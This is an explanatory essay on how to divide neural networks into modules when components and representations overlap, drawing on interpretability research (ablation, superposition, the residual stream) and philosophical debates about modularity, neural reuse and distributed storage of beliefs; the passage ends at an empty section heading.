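# Dividing neural networks into modules when components and representations are not matched one to one

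## Components, representations and the ways they can be matched

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers used in these steps until the outputs are good, so researchers have to study the network after training to learn how it works. They usually start by dividing it into parts, called components, and asking what each one represents or does.

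In the simplest division, each representation involves only one component, and that component takes part in no other representation, so the link between them is exclusive. Trained networks seldom divide this way. A component often takes part in many representations, and a representation often involves many components, so the links are non-exclusive. ("Exclusive" and "non-exclusive" are plain descriptions here, not established terms.) It is then unclear whether the network still has modules, meaning parts that are separable from the rest in some stated sense. Philosophers disagree about what that sense should be.

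### The parts of a network

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activation depends on the input. A layer is a group of neurons that operate in parallel, and their activations become the input of the next layer.

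A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a particular mix of neurons, such as neuron 4 going up and neuron 9 going down by half as much. A subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, contains every point that can be reached from the origin by combining a few chosen directions. It need not line up with any single neuron's axis.

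Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer then does two things. Its attention heads move information between tokens: each head works out how much weight to give each token it can look at, and copies some information across accordingly. A block of ordinary neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

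$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Layers read from it and add to it, and whatever a layer writes into a subspace stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A single attention head works with a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. But the stream's dimensions are in short supply, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have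 written to the stream for every dimension.

The residual stream also has no natural axes. If we rotated it and adjusted every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the network would behave exactly the same. Inside an MLP the axes do matter, because the ReLU or other activation function acts on each neuron separately. The stream's lack of natural axes is one reason the candidate components include subspaces as well as neurons and heads.

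### What it means to represent something

In much of machine learning, any internal activation counts as a "representation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three stricter criteria: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. In Harding's toy example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it did so because it took "waltzes" for a verb, then something inside it misrepresented a noun. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to information and use but drops the requirement about error, on the ground that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. For dividing networks, the criteria of information and use matter a great deal, while the disagreement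 about error matters little.

A state can carry information about something without representing it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, yet nobody would say that the pond represents the word. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations, raise the same problem. A successful probe shows that the information is present, perhaps in a form that other layers could use, but not that the network uses it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three notions of representation: states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system uses. In what follows, a representation is an internal state or structure that carries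 information about something and that the network uses.

Papers use the closely related term "feature" in different senses. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. Other papers use it for a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and refer separately to the direction that represents the property.

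### Why divide a network, and how to test a division

Millière and Buckner point out that a single formula for a whole language model would be complete but would explain nothing about why the model did what it did in a given case. Explaining that requires identifying the model's parts, what each can do and how they interact, so that someone can predict what will happen if one of them changes. Dividing a model into parts also matters in practice. Sun and Guyon (2023) observe in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that model editing, which tries to correct one thing a model does without damaging the rest, depends on the task being divisible into parts.

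Neurons would be the easiest parts to use if each responded to only one feature, but in real networks some respond to several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the ideal with an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found some that respond to several things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that attention heads and individual weights have the same problem, and lists the choice of parts among the field's core open problems.

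The basic test for any kind of component is ablation, which means removing the component or overwriting its activations to see what the network can no longer do. Researchers can switch off a neuron or an attention head, or erase a subspace while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. Activation patching is a less disruptive version that swaps in activations from another input. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model given the prompt "The capital of Germany is". If replacing one component's activations with those from the same sentence about France changes the answer from Berlin to Paris, that component probably carries information the model uses to answer.

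A single ablation is weak evidence that two functions are separate, because the damaged function may just be more fragile. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which ablating one component harms the first function and spares the second, while ablating another component does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this standard to subspaces as well as neurons in artificial networks.

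### The table of components and representations

A table makes the possible matches easy to see. Put components in the rows and representations in the columns, and mark a cell when the component helps to carry the representation. Suppose a toy image network has three neurons and represents the colour, shape and position of an object. With exclusive links, each row and each column has one mark:

| | Colour | Shape | Position |
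|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | ✓ | | |
| Neuron 2 | | ✓ | |
| Neuron 3 | | | ✓ |

Ablating any neuron here removes one representation and leaves the other two alone. Now add a few overlaps:

| | Colour | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Neuron 2 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Neuron 3 | | | ✓ |

Assume that losing any marked neuron does noticeable damage. Shape and position share neuron 2 but still pass the double-dissociation test, because ablating neuron 1 harms shape and spares position, while ablating neuron 3 harms position and spares shape. Colour and position also pass. Colour and shape fail, because the only way to harm colour is to ablate neuron 1, which also harms shape. So two representations that share a component can still be doubly dissociated, provided each also has a component that the other lacks.

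In the last case every cell has a mark:

| | Colour | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Neuron 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Neuron 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Ablating any component now harms every representation, so the network looks holistic, meaning that no division into parts would separate one representation from the others. It may not be, because a mark records that a component contributes but not how much. Suppose colour accounted for 98 per cent of neuron 1's variation, shape and position accounted for 1 per cent each, and the other two neurons were similarly lopsided. An experimenter who marked every contribution, however small, would mark all nine cells, while one who used a 5 per cent cut-off would mark three.

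The marks also hide the pattern of the contributions, which is the more serious loss. Write $c$, $s$ and $p$ for the strengths of the colour, shape and position signals, and suppose the three neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = 2c + s + p, \qquad n_2 = c + 2s + p, \qquad n_3 = c + s + 2p.$$

All nine cells get a mark, but a later layer can still recover colour exactly, as $(3n_1 - n_2 - n_3)/4$, and can recover shape and position in the same way. If all three neurons instead computed $c + s + p$, the table would be identical, but no later layer could tell colour from shape. A full table therefore doesn't show whether later layers can separate the signals. The table also depends on which components are used as rows. If the rows were well-chosen subspaces instead of neurons, the first network's table would be much emptier.

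Components can share jobs without themselves overlapping. Sun and Guyon call a division "hard" when its parts are exclusive and "soft" when they overlap. The toy network's three separate neurons are a hard division in all three tables, including the one with every cell marked.

### Four things "shared" can mean

Writers who say that a network shares its representations or components may mean any of four arrangements. The examples below are illustrative and include the result one would expect from an ablation.

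| What is shared | Example in a network | Expected result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One component serves many representations | An MLP neuron fires both for legal citations and for cooking terms | Both suffer together |
| One representation extends over many components | "The subject is plural" is a direction involving hundreds of neurons | Losing one neuron does slight damage |
| Several components each hold a full copy | Two attention heads both write the identity of the previous token into the stream | Nothing happens until the last copy goes |
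| Many components read one stored representation | One head writes the subject's gender into the stream, and later heads use it for pronouns and for names | Losing a reader costs one use; erasing the stored item costs all of them |

A neuron that serves several representations is usually called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use the term only if the neuron responds strongly to two concepts and intervening on it changes behaviour connected with each. A representation that extends over many components is classically called "distributed". It is associated with what early researchers called graceful degradation, the tendency of a network to get gradually worse as parts fail rather than collapse suddenly.

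Evidence for copies is harder to interpret. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads with little visible effect. Those heads might duplicate one another or do nothing important, and ablating them one at a time will not show which. Storage that many components can read follows almost directly from the design Elhage and colleagues describe for the residual stream, since all later layers can access anything one layer writes.

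An argument about one of these arrangements need not hold for the others. Showing that no single neuron represents colour does not show that any neuron represents both colour and something else, because three neurons might represent colour together and nothing else. Two functions can also be separable even if they use the same stored item. For example, one can ablate the heads that choose pronouns without affecting the choice of names, and vice versa. One cannot, however, change the stored item for one function without changing it for the other.

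The table of marks does little to distinguish the arrangements. A column with three marks could mean that three components each hold a third of the signal or that each holds all of it. Researchers have not settled which is true of refusal, a chat model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. They have found a single direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may be only one of several structures behind refusal, across multiple layers and components. Whether those structures would be pieces of one representation or spare copies of it matters a lot to anyone trying to remove it.

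### Superposition

The arrangement that has received the most attention is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require that a single decoder be able to recover the features to within a stated error. Without this condition, an arbitrary set of overlapping directions could qualify.

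Their smallest example stores two features in one number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$ is stored. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is zero, as if both were absent. If each feature is present independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on one in ten thousand. Recovering the features this well requires a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU. The best linear function of $h$ captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

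Superposition over a layer's neurons makes some of them polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions, not by what neurons respond to.

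Superposition also does not determine whether a network is modular. According to Saha and colleagues, superposition and distributed coding describe how a layer represents features, whereas a double dissociation shows whether one computation can fail while another continues.

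## What philosophers mean by a module, and whether modules can share parts

Whether a network's modules can share parts depends on what counts as a module. Most definitions come from a long debate about whether the human mind consists of distinct systems. Some define a module by the information it can access, and others by how strongly its parts interact, how they are connected, or what happens when they are damaged. Two systems can be separate in one of these ways and still share parts.

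### Fodor: systems with private information

Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) framed the philosophical debate about modules. Fodor thought that perception and language depend on modules, such as a system for recognising faces or one for parsing sentences, while reasoning and decision-making do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine marks of a module. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, starts automatically when given suitable input, works fast and has intermediate steps that the rest of the mind cannot access. It also draws on little outside information, gives fairly simple outputs, has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops in children on a characteristic schedule. To count as a module, a system needs most of these marks, each to an appreciable degree.

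The limit on outside information, which Fodor called informational encapsulation, matters most. An encapsulated system uses only its input and the information it stores itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system cannot use what the person knows about their lengths.

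Encapsulation restricts the flow of information, so it does not directly rule out shared hardware. Two encapsulated systems could use the same circuit to compare brightnesses, as long as the circuit kept no information from one use to the next. Sharing a memory would weaken encapsulation, because each system could read what the other wrote there. Anderson, in *Neural reuse* (2010), predicts that encapsulation will generally be weak where systems share parts, since each will have access to information that the others store and manipulate. That seems right for parts that store information but too strong for parts that only transform it. Transformers are a difficult case because all their layers share the residual stream. An attention head would be encapsulated only to the extent that its weights confine it to a small subspace of that stream.

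One of the nine marks, fixed neural architecture, concerns hardware. In its strong form, it requires that a system's circuitry be fairly limited in extent and serve only that system. The evidence for such dedicated circuitry is poor. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, which researchers once thought was dedicated to producing speech, also helps people recognise and sequence actions. But a Fodorian module needs only most of the marks, so a system without dedicated circuitry could still qualify.

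It can also be unclear where a module ends. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" report hearing "da". Hearing seems to have drawn on vision, which would breach encapsulation. But if speech perception is one system with both auditory and visual inputs, it used no outside information. Colombo (2013), in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate*, argues more broadly that Fodor never specified how little outside information a system may use, or how narrow its subject matter must be, so neither property picks out modules reliably.

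### Simon: strong interactions inside, weak ones between

An older definition, from Simon (1962) in *The architecture of complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside them. It doesn't mention information. Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *The Architecture of Complexity*, mentions Simon's example of heat flowing through an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run. Over the long run, it is affected by how warm the other rooms are overall, but hardly by which of their cubicles were hot.

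Suppose cubicles $a$ and $b$ are in one room and $c$ and $d$ in another. With invented numbers for how readily heat passes between each pair, the building might look like this:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | – | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $b$ | 10 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 10 |
| $d$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | – |

The two rooms are easy to see. Now suppose $b$ exchanges heat at a rate of 10 with each of the other three. If we group $b$ with $a$, its strong interactions with $c$ and $d$ cross the boundary between modules, and if we group it with $c$ and $d$, its strong interaction with $a$ does. Near-decomposability therefore allows many weak links between modules, but not a part that two modules both use heavily.

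### Network science: densely connected groups

Network scientists have turned much the same idea into a measurement, and Colombo recommends it to philosophers as a cure for vagueness. A researcher draws the system as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and looks for groups of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest. A prominent measure, by Mark Newman, counts the edges inside the groups and subtracts the number one would expect by chance. In symbols,

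$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $m$ is the total number of edges, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of edge-ends at that group's nodes. Take two triangles joined by a single edge, which makes seven edges in all. Treating each triangle as a group gives $Q = 2 \times (3/7 - 1/4)$, or about 0.36. Treating the whole graph as one group gives zero.

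Suppose the triangles share a corner, like a bow tie. The shared node belongs equally to both, but this version of the measure allows each node only one group. The score falls to about 0.11, whichever triangle the node is assigned to. One solution is to allow overlapping groups, so that the node can belong to both. Another is to group the edges instead of the nodes, since each of the bow tie's six edges belongs to just one triangle.

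So these modules can share parts if the method allows overlap. Anderson does not object to these modules. Developmental biologists already use "module" for sets of interacting genes or proteins that share members and are often part of larger modules.

The measurement is precise, but what it measures depends on prior choices. Colombo distinguishes structural modules, based on physical connections, from functional modules, based on correlations in activity, and effective modules, based on causal influence. The same system could divide differently under each definition. A densely connected group also need not have a specialised role. Colombo cites the psychologist Clark Barrett's suggestion that the wiring of brains might have become more modular simply because brains grew, without selection for new specialisations.

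### Carruthers: systems that can fail separately

In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Peter Carruthers defends massive modularity, the thesis that the mind consists mostly or entirely of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. This thesis would be untenable under Fodor's definition of a module, because reasoning can draw on almost anything a person knows. Carruthers therefore uses a much weaker definition, under which a module can be simply "a dissociable functional component". A hi-fi system is modular in this sense, because its owner can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck.

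Carruthers does not require encapsulation in Fodor's sense, only that a module be unable to use *all* outside information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers also drops strong localisation, so modules can share parts. The remaining requirements are that damage can impair the system selectively and that other systems cannot inspect its internal workings. Components shared by many modules could explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that otherwise looks like evidence for a single general ability.

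Other writers ask even less of the hardware. Evolutionary psychologists usually count any mechanism with its own evolved function as a module, and Colombo notes that such a mechanism can be a circuit spread over several brain regions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two conceptions associated with Noam Chomsky, in which a module is either a body of innate representations or a mental capacity described in the abstract. Neither carries any requirement about which neurons do the work. (Propositional modularity, despite the name, is a thesis about whether individual beliefs are separate states.)

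Carruthers's main argument for massive modularity, however, uses a stronger condition, separate modifiability. He argues that complex organisms evolve step by step, so natural selection must be able to alter one component without disturbing the rest. A shared part may threaten this condition more than it threatens dissociability, which concerns what survives when a part breaks.

### Anderson's case from neural reuse

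Anderson argues that the brain evolved to share its parts because putting an existing circuit to a new use often takes fewer resources than building another. If so, a typical brain region should serve many functions. To test this, Anderson reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven areas, including vision, language, mathematics, emotion and the control of action. Each experiment subtracted the activity measured during a control task to isolate the function of interest. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven areas. Dividing the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions gave the same pattern.

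Different kinds of task used many of the same brain regions, but each kind had its own pattern of regions that were active together. Anderson explains this by distinguishing a region's "working", the low-level operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks to which that operation contributes. A region may have one working and many uses, depending on which other regions are active with it.

Carruthers welcomed reuse and predicted that modules would share parts wherever they could without losing too much efficiency. Anderson thinks this concession undermines massive modularity. If each function needs a separately modifiable system, the systems cannot consist of shared parts. In a hi-fi, several components use the same amplifier and speakers but remain separate units. Anderson compares the brain to a boom-box, whose radio and tape player share knobs, transistors and chips, so that a new chip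 meant to improve the radio might also change how tapes sound. In one experiment Anderson cites, changing people's motor system through repeated use affected how they processed language. In another, children's reading comprehension improved after they handled objects.

Brain images cannot establish how much sharing there is, because two separate circuits may lie too close together for a scanner to distinguish, and activity may spread to a region that contributes nothing. Anderson accepts both possibilities and gives more weight to interference between tasks, but calls the case "more suggestive than definitive". Interference is better evidence because two functions with no common part would be less likely to disrupt each other.

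Anderson thinks reuse conflicts only with theories that need modules to be separately modifiable. Two of the eight modules in ACT-R, a computer model of cognition, could use the same brain regions, because nothing essential in the theory depends on modifying them separately.

### The reply: modules can share parts

The philosophers Ritchie and Carruthers (2010), in *Massive modularity is consistent with most forms of neural reuse*, answered that the conflict disappears once both theses are stated carefully. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

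1. A module, in Carruthers's sense, is a functionally dissociable system. It need not have circuitry to itself.
2. Two systems are dissociable if each can fail while the other keeps working.
3. Systems that share some parts can meet this condition, because one can disrupt the parts they do not share.
4. At the limit, two modules could share all their processing parts and differ only in the connections among them.
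5. The data that Anderson cites support no form of reuse stronger than this.
6. So massive modularity is consistent with the reuse for which there is evidence.

They allow that a stronger version of reuse, which Anderson seems to favour, would be inconsistent with massive modularity.

The third step is sound, as the example of shape and position in the toy image network showed. The first step is a choice of definition, and someone who thinks modules must be encapsulated or separately modifiable will reject it. The fifth depends on the imaging data and is subject to their limits. Ritchie and Carruthers also point out that those data are compatible with no sharing at all, if neighbouring circuits belong to different modules. Modularity could survive whether or not the circuits turn out to be shared, so they can make both arguments, although Anderson objects that they cannot. But Anderson is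 right that if no circuits are shared, reuse is refuted rather than reconciled with modularity.

The fourth step is the surprising one. Suppose three units, P, Q and R, carry out two functions. Function A sends a signal from P to Q to R, while function B sends it from P to R to Q. The table from the image network now needs rows for the connections as well:

| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
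| Unit P | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unit Q | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unit R | ✓ | ✓ |
| Connection P→Q | ✓ | |
| Connection Q→R | ✓ | |
| Connection P→R | | ✓ |
| Connection R→Q | | ✓ |

Destroying any unit damages both functions, but cutting P→Q stops A and spares B, while cutting P→R stops B and spares A. The two functions are therefore doubly dissociable by cutting connections. Each of these connections belongs to only one module, so the modules "share all their parts" only if connections don't count as parts. The bow tie also had shared nodes and exclusive edges.

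The connections carry signals, but the shared units do all the transforming. Function A needs both, so it doesn't follow that the connections alone are the modules. Cutting a connection may stop only one function, and one could rewire A without touching B, but any change to what unit Q does would alter both. The reply thus preserves dissociability, but only the wiring can be modified separately. Carruthers does say that shared parts make two systems less able to vary independently. When all the units are shared, the systems lose most of that independence, which the argument from evolution depends on.

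The example also needs a way to control whether P's signal goes to Q or R. If P always sends its signal to both, the two functions will run at once and interfere. Anderson reports that Ritchie and Carruthers, among others, raised this as a difficulty for reuse, and points to a proposed network that can route its outputs selectively even though its connections are fixed. If a separate switch does the routing, the functions do not share its settings either.

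Units and connections are harder to distinguish in an artificial network. A neuron's incoming weights are its connections, and without them one ReLU neuron is much like another. The claim that two functions share neurons but differ in their connections therefore means that they use different weights, which researchers can test.

### From pairs of modules to whole systems

Anderson replies that the shared-parts argument proves too little. Any theory of the brain, including one without modules, allows that disrupting some parts will impair one system and spare another. Even a committed modularist would find it too strong to claim that this holds for *any* part and *any* two modules. Anderson is concerned with the effect on all the other systems, because disrupting a part of one system might spare a second and still damage many others.

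There is a claim in between, namely that for every pair of modules some disruption separates them. It sounds strong enough for massive modularity, but three functions running on three parts show that it is not:

| | Function A | Function B | Function C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Part 2 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Part 3 | | ✓ | ✓ |

Every pair of functions passes the double-dissociation test. Ablating part 1 harms A but not B, ablating part 3 harms B but not A, and similar ablations separate the other pairs. However, every ablation harms at least two of the three functions.

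The gap is wider in larger systems. There are 252 ways to choose five parts out of ten, and any two of these sets each include a part that the other lacks. If each set supported a different function, ten parts could support 252 functions, and every pair of functions would be doubly dissociable. Yet losing any one part would damage 126 functions. At most ten functions could each have a part that no other function uses.

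Anderson is right, then, that separating modules two at a time is not enough, because the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of dissociability requires that damage to a system have little or no effect on other systems in general. Modules can meet that standard and still share most of their parts, as long as each has at least one part, perhaps a connection, that no other module needs. Whether the brain's systems have such parts is an empirical question, and counting how many tasks activate each region cannot settle it. A region can be active in nine kinds of task and still contain connections that matter to only one. Anderson's own finding that tasks differ in which regions are active together is at least compatible with such connections. So the data don't establish the incompatibility Anderson claims, but the reply doesn't show that these private parts exist either.

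Anderson argues that modules need some functional characteristics, such as relative encapsulation or separability, and that these limit how a brain can implement them. He therefore rejects the kind of solution suggested by the commentators Jungé and Dennett, which defines modules in an abstract program, as a software engineer might, and leaves the hardware open. This position is firmer than the one the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to him, which is that reuse mainly threatens the anatomical claim that each module has its own patch of brain.

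### Zerilli: smaller units and spare copies

Toskos Dils and Flusberg (2010), in *Massive redeployment or distributed modularity?*, object that Anderson's theory of reuse gives each circuit a fixed working, or operation, and maps each high-level behaviour onto a definite set of circuits, whatever the context. This leaves the theory open to some of the criticisms made of modules. Seen this way, the theory still has an exclusive link, but between a small circuit and its operation rather than between a brain region and its task.

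The philosopher John Zerilli asks whether anything at that level should be called a module. He treats dissociability as essential, so a unit that cannot be separated from the rest is not a module. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Zerilli concludes that the dissociable units in the brain have little in common with the modules of psychology. The best candidates are cortical columns, small groups of neurons that might handle some aspect of detecting an edge, rather than anything as large as vision or language. Even these may not qualify, because in a densely connected brain the surrounding network can influence a column so strongly that the column no longer has a specialised job.

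Many psychologists take patients who lose one ability and keep others as evidence for larger modules. Zerilli, in *Neural Redundancy and Its Relation to Neural Reuse*, accepts that such dissociations occur but explains them by redundancy. Suppose that two abilities need the same kind of circuit and the brain contains two copies, one for each. Damage to one copy would then harm one ability and spare the other, even though neither ability had a module of the traditional sort. Anderson's theory also allows for such copies, since it doesn't require the brain to have only one circuit for each working. The two abilities would share a type of circuit, but each would have its own copy.

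## The argument that distributed storage leaves no separate parts

The dispute over neural reuse was about whole abilities, such as vision and language. A similar question is whether a network that stores many facts in one set of weights has a separate part for each fact. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some networks do not, and that if human memory works like those networks, then beliefs do not exist. The claim about networks matters more for modularity, and researchers can now test a similar claim by trying to change one fact in a language model.

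### Propositional modularity

In everyday psychology, we explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues think these explanations assume that such states have three properties, which they group under the name propositional modularity. Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. They are semantically interpretable, meaning each has a content, such as "dogs have fur". They are also causally active, so a particular belief can help produce an action or a further belief on one occasion and have no effect on another.

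For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Or suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief alone that the butler is lying. Everyday psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about which belief Clouseau relied on, even though both were available.

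Fodor's modularity is a different thesis, about whole systems and the information they can use. A mind with one general reasoning system could store each of its beliefs separately without being modular in Fodor's sense. Conversely, a system for recognising faces could be encapsulated, as Fodor's modularity requires, and still store all its faces in the same set of weights.

Older models of memory fit propositional modularity easily. In a semantic network (a diagram of concepts, not a neural network), each proposition has its own node. Removing "cats have paws" means deleting one node, and it makes sense to ask whether a particular memory search reached that node.

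### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish. Ten were true and six were false. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 weights, plus five biases, which are constants added to a unit's total. Eight input units coded the animal and eight coded the attribute:

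| Sentence | Animal code | Attribute code | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified sentences outside its training set, such as "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

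In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units took part in each answer, and each of them helped to encode many sentences. Some of this sharing came from the designers' input codes, which overlap. For example, the codes for all three animals use the first two units, and "have fleas" switches on every unit that "have fur" does.

Network B learned the same sixteen sentences as Network A and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues found no set of differences they could identify as the representation of the new fact.

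That comparison is weaker than it looks because training can reach many different settings of the weights that give the same answers. Two networks trained separately may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the fact about fish eggs. A better test would be to start from Network A, add only that fact, and see what else changes.

### The argument and its conditional conclusion

The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. They spread information widely over their weights and biases, their hidden units have no recognisable meaning one at a time, and their designers offer them as theories of psychology itself, not of the machinery beneath it. For these networks the argument runs roughly as follows:

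1. Everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity.
2. In these networks, each weight helps to encode many propositions, and the information about each proposition is spread through the network.
3. So the network has no separate part or state that represents one particular proposition.
4. So it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition caused a particular answer.
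5. So nothing in the network could be a belief, as everyday psychology understands beliefs.
6. Therefore, if such networks give the best account of human memory, beliefs do not exist.

Network A illustrates step 4. When it judges "Dogs have fur", the signal passes through weights that also encode the fact that fish have gills. If the representation of a fact is just the set of weights that encode it, then both representations are active whenever either one is. Clouseau would then be unable to use his belief about the train without also activating his belief about the hotel.

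Ramsey and colleagues conclude only that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs do not exist. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory does work that way. Someone who is certain that beliefs exist can accept the argument and conclude that human memory is not a network of this kind. The conditional form also lets Ramsey and colleagues set aside the complaint that such tiny models would never scale up to a human's store of beliefs. If the complaint is right, human memory does not work like Network A, but their conditional claim can still be true.

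Their second argument is about kinds. Network A, Network B and indefinitely many others could all store the fact that dogs have fur without sharing any feature describable in terms of weights and units. In everyday psychology, the people who believe that dogs have fur are a real psychological group, but under the theory of these networks they would be a miscellaneous collection.

### Separate storage that is hard to see

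One objection that bears directly on modules is that the network may store its facts separately in a way nobody has noticed. A computer can scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone who knows the addresses can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such a hidden arrangement, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They reply that the critic has to show that such an arrangement is likely, not just possible.

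It is at least easy to build. Suppose a unit computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has to give the answer $a$ to the input $(1, 1)$ and the answer $b$ to the input $(1, -1)$. The weights must then be

$$w_1 = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Both weights depend on both facts, so step 2 is true of this unit. But if we add $d/2$ to $w_1$ and subtract $d/2$ from $w_2$, the second answer changes from $b$ to $b + d$ and the first does not change. Each fact has its own direction in the space of possible weights, even though neither has a weight to itself, so step 3 does not follow from step 2.

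However, adding a third input can make it impossible to change one answer alone. The input $(2, 0)$ is the sum of the first two, so its answer must be $a + b$, and any change to the second answer also changes the first or the third. In general, one can change a single answer of a linear layer while keeping others exactly fixed only if its input is not a linear combination of the inputs for those others. Networks with nonlinear units, including Network A, have more freedom, but how much depends on the network.

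Two other versions of the objection place beliefs outside the weights. One is that a belief is perhaps the characteristic pattern of activation that a sentence produces in Network A's four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs outlast activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but the corresponding pattern would exist only while they were thinking about it.

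The critic can then say that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The reply is that these lasting dispositions do not act separately. The network has a disposition to respond in one way to the hotel sentence, but it is hard to say what it would mean for that disposition to play a part, or no part, in the response to the butler sentence. This reply is convincing for Network A, which takes in one sentence, gives one verdict, and never infers one stored fact from another. It is less convincing for a transformer, which may compute an intermediate result in one layer and use it in a later one. An experimenter can overwrite that result and see whether the answer changes.

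### Two meanings of "distributed"

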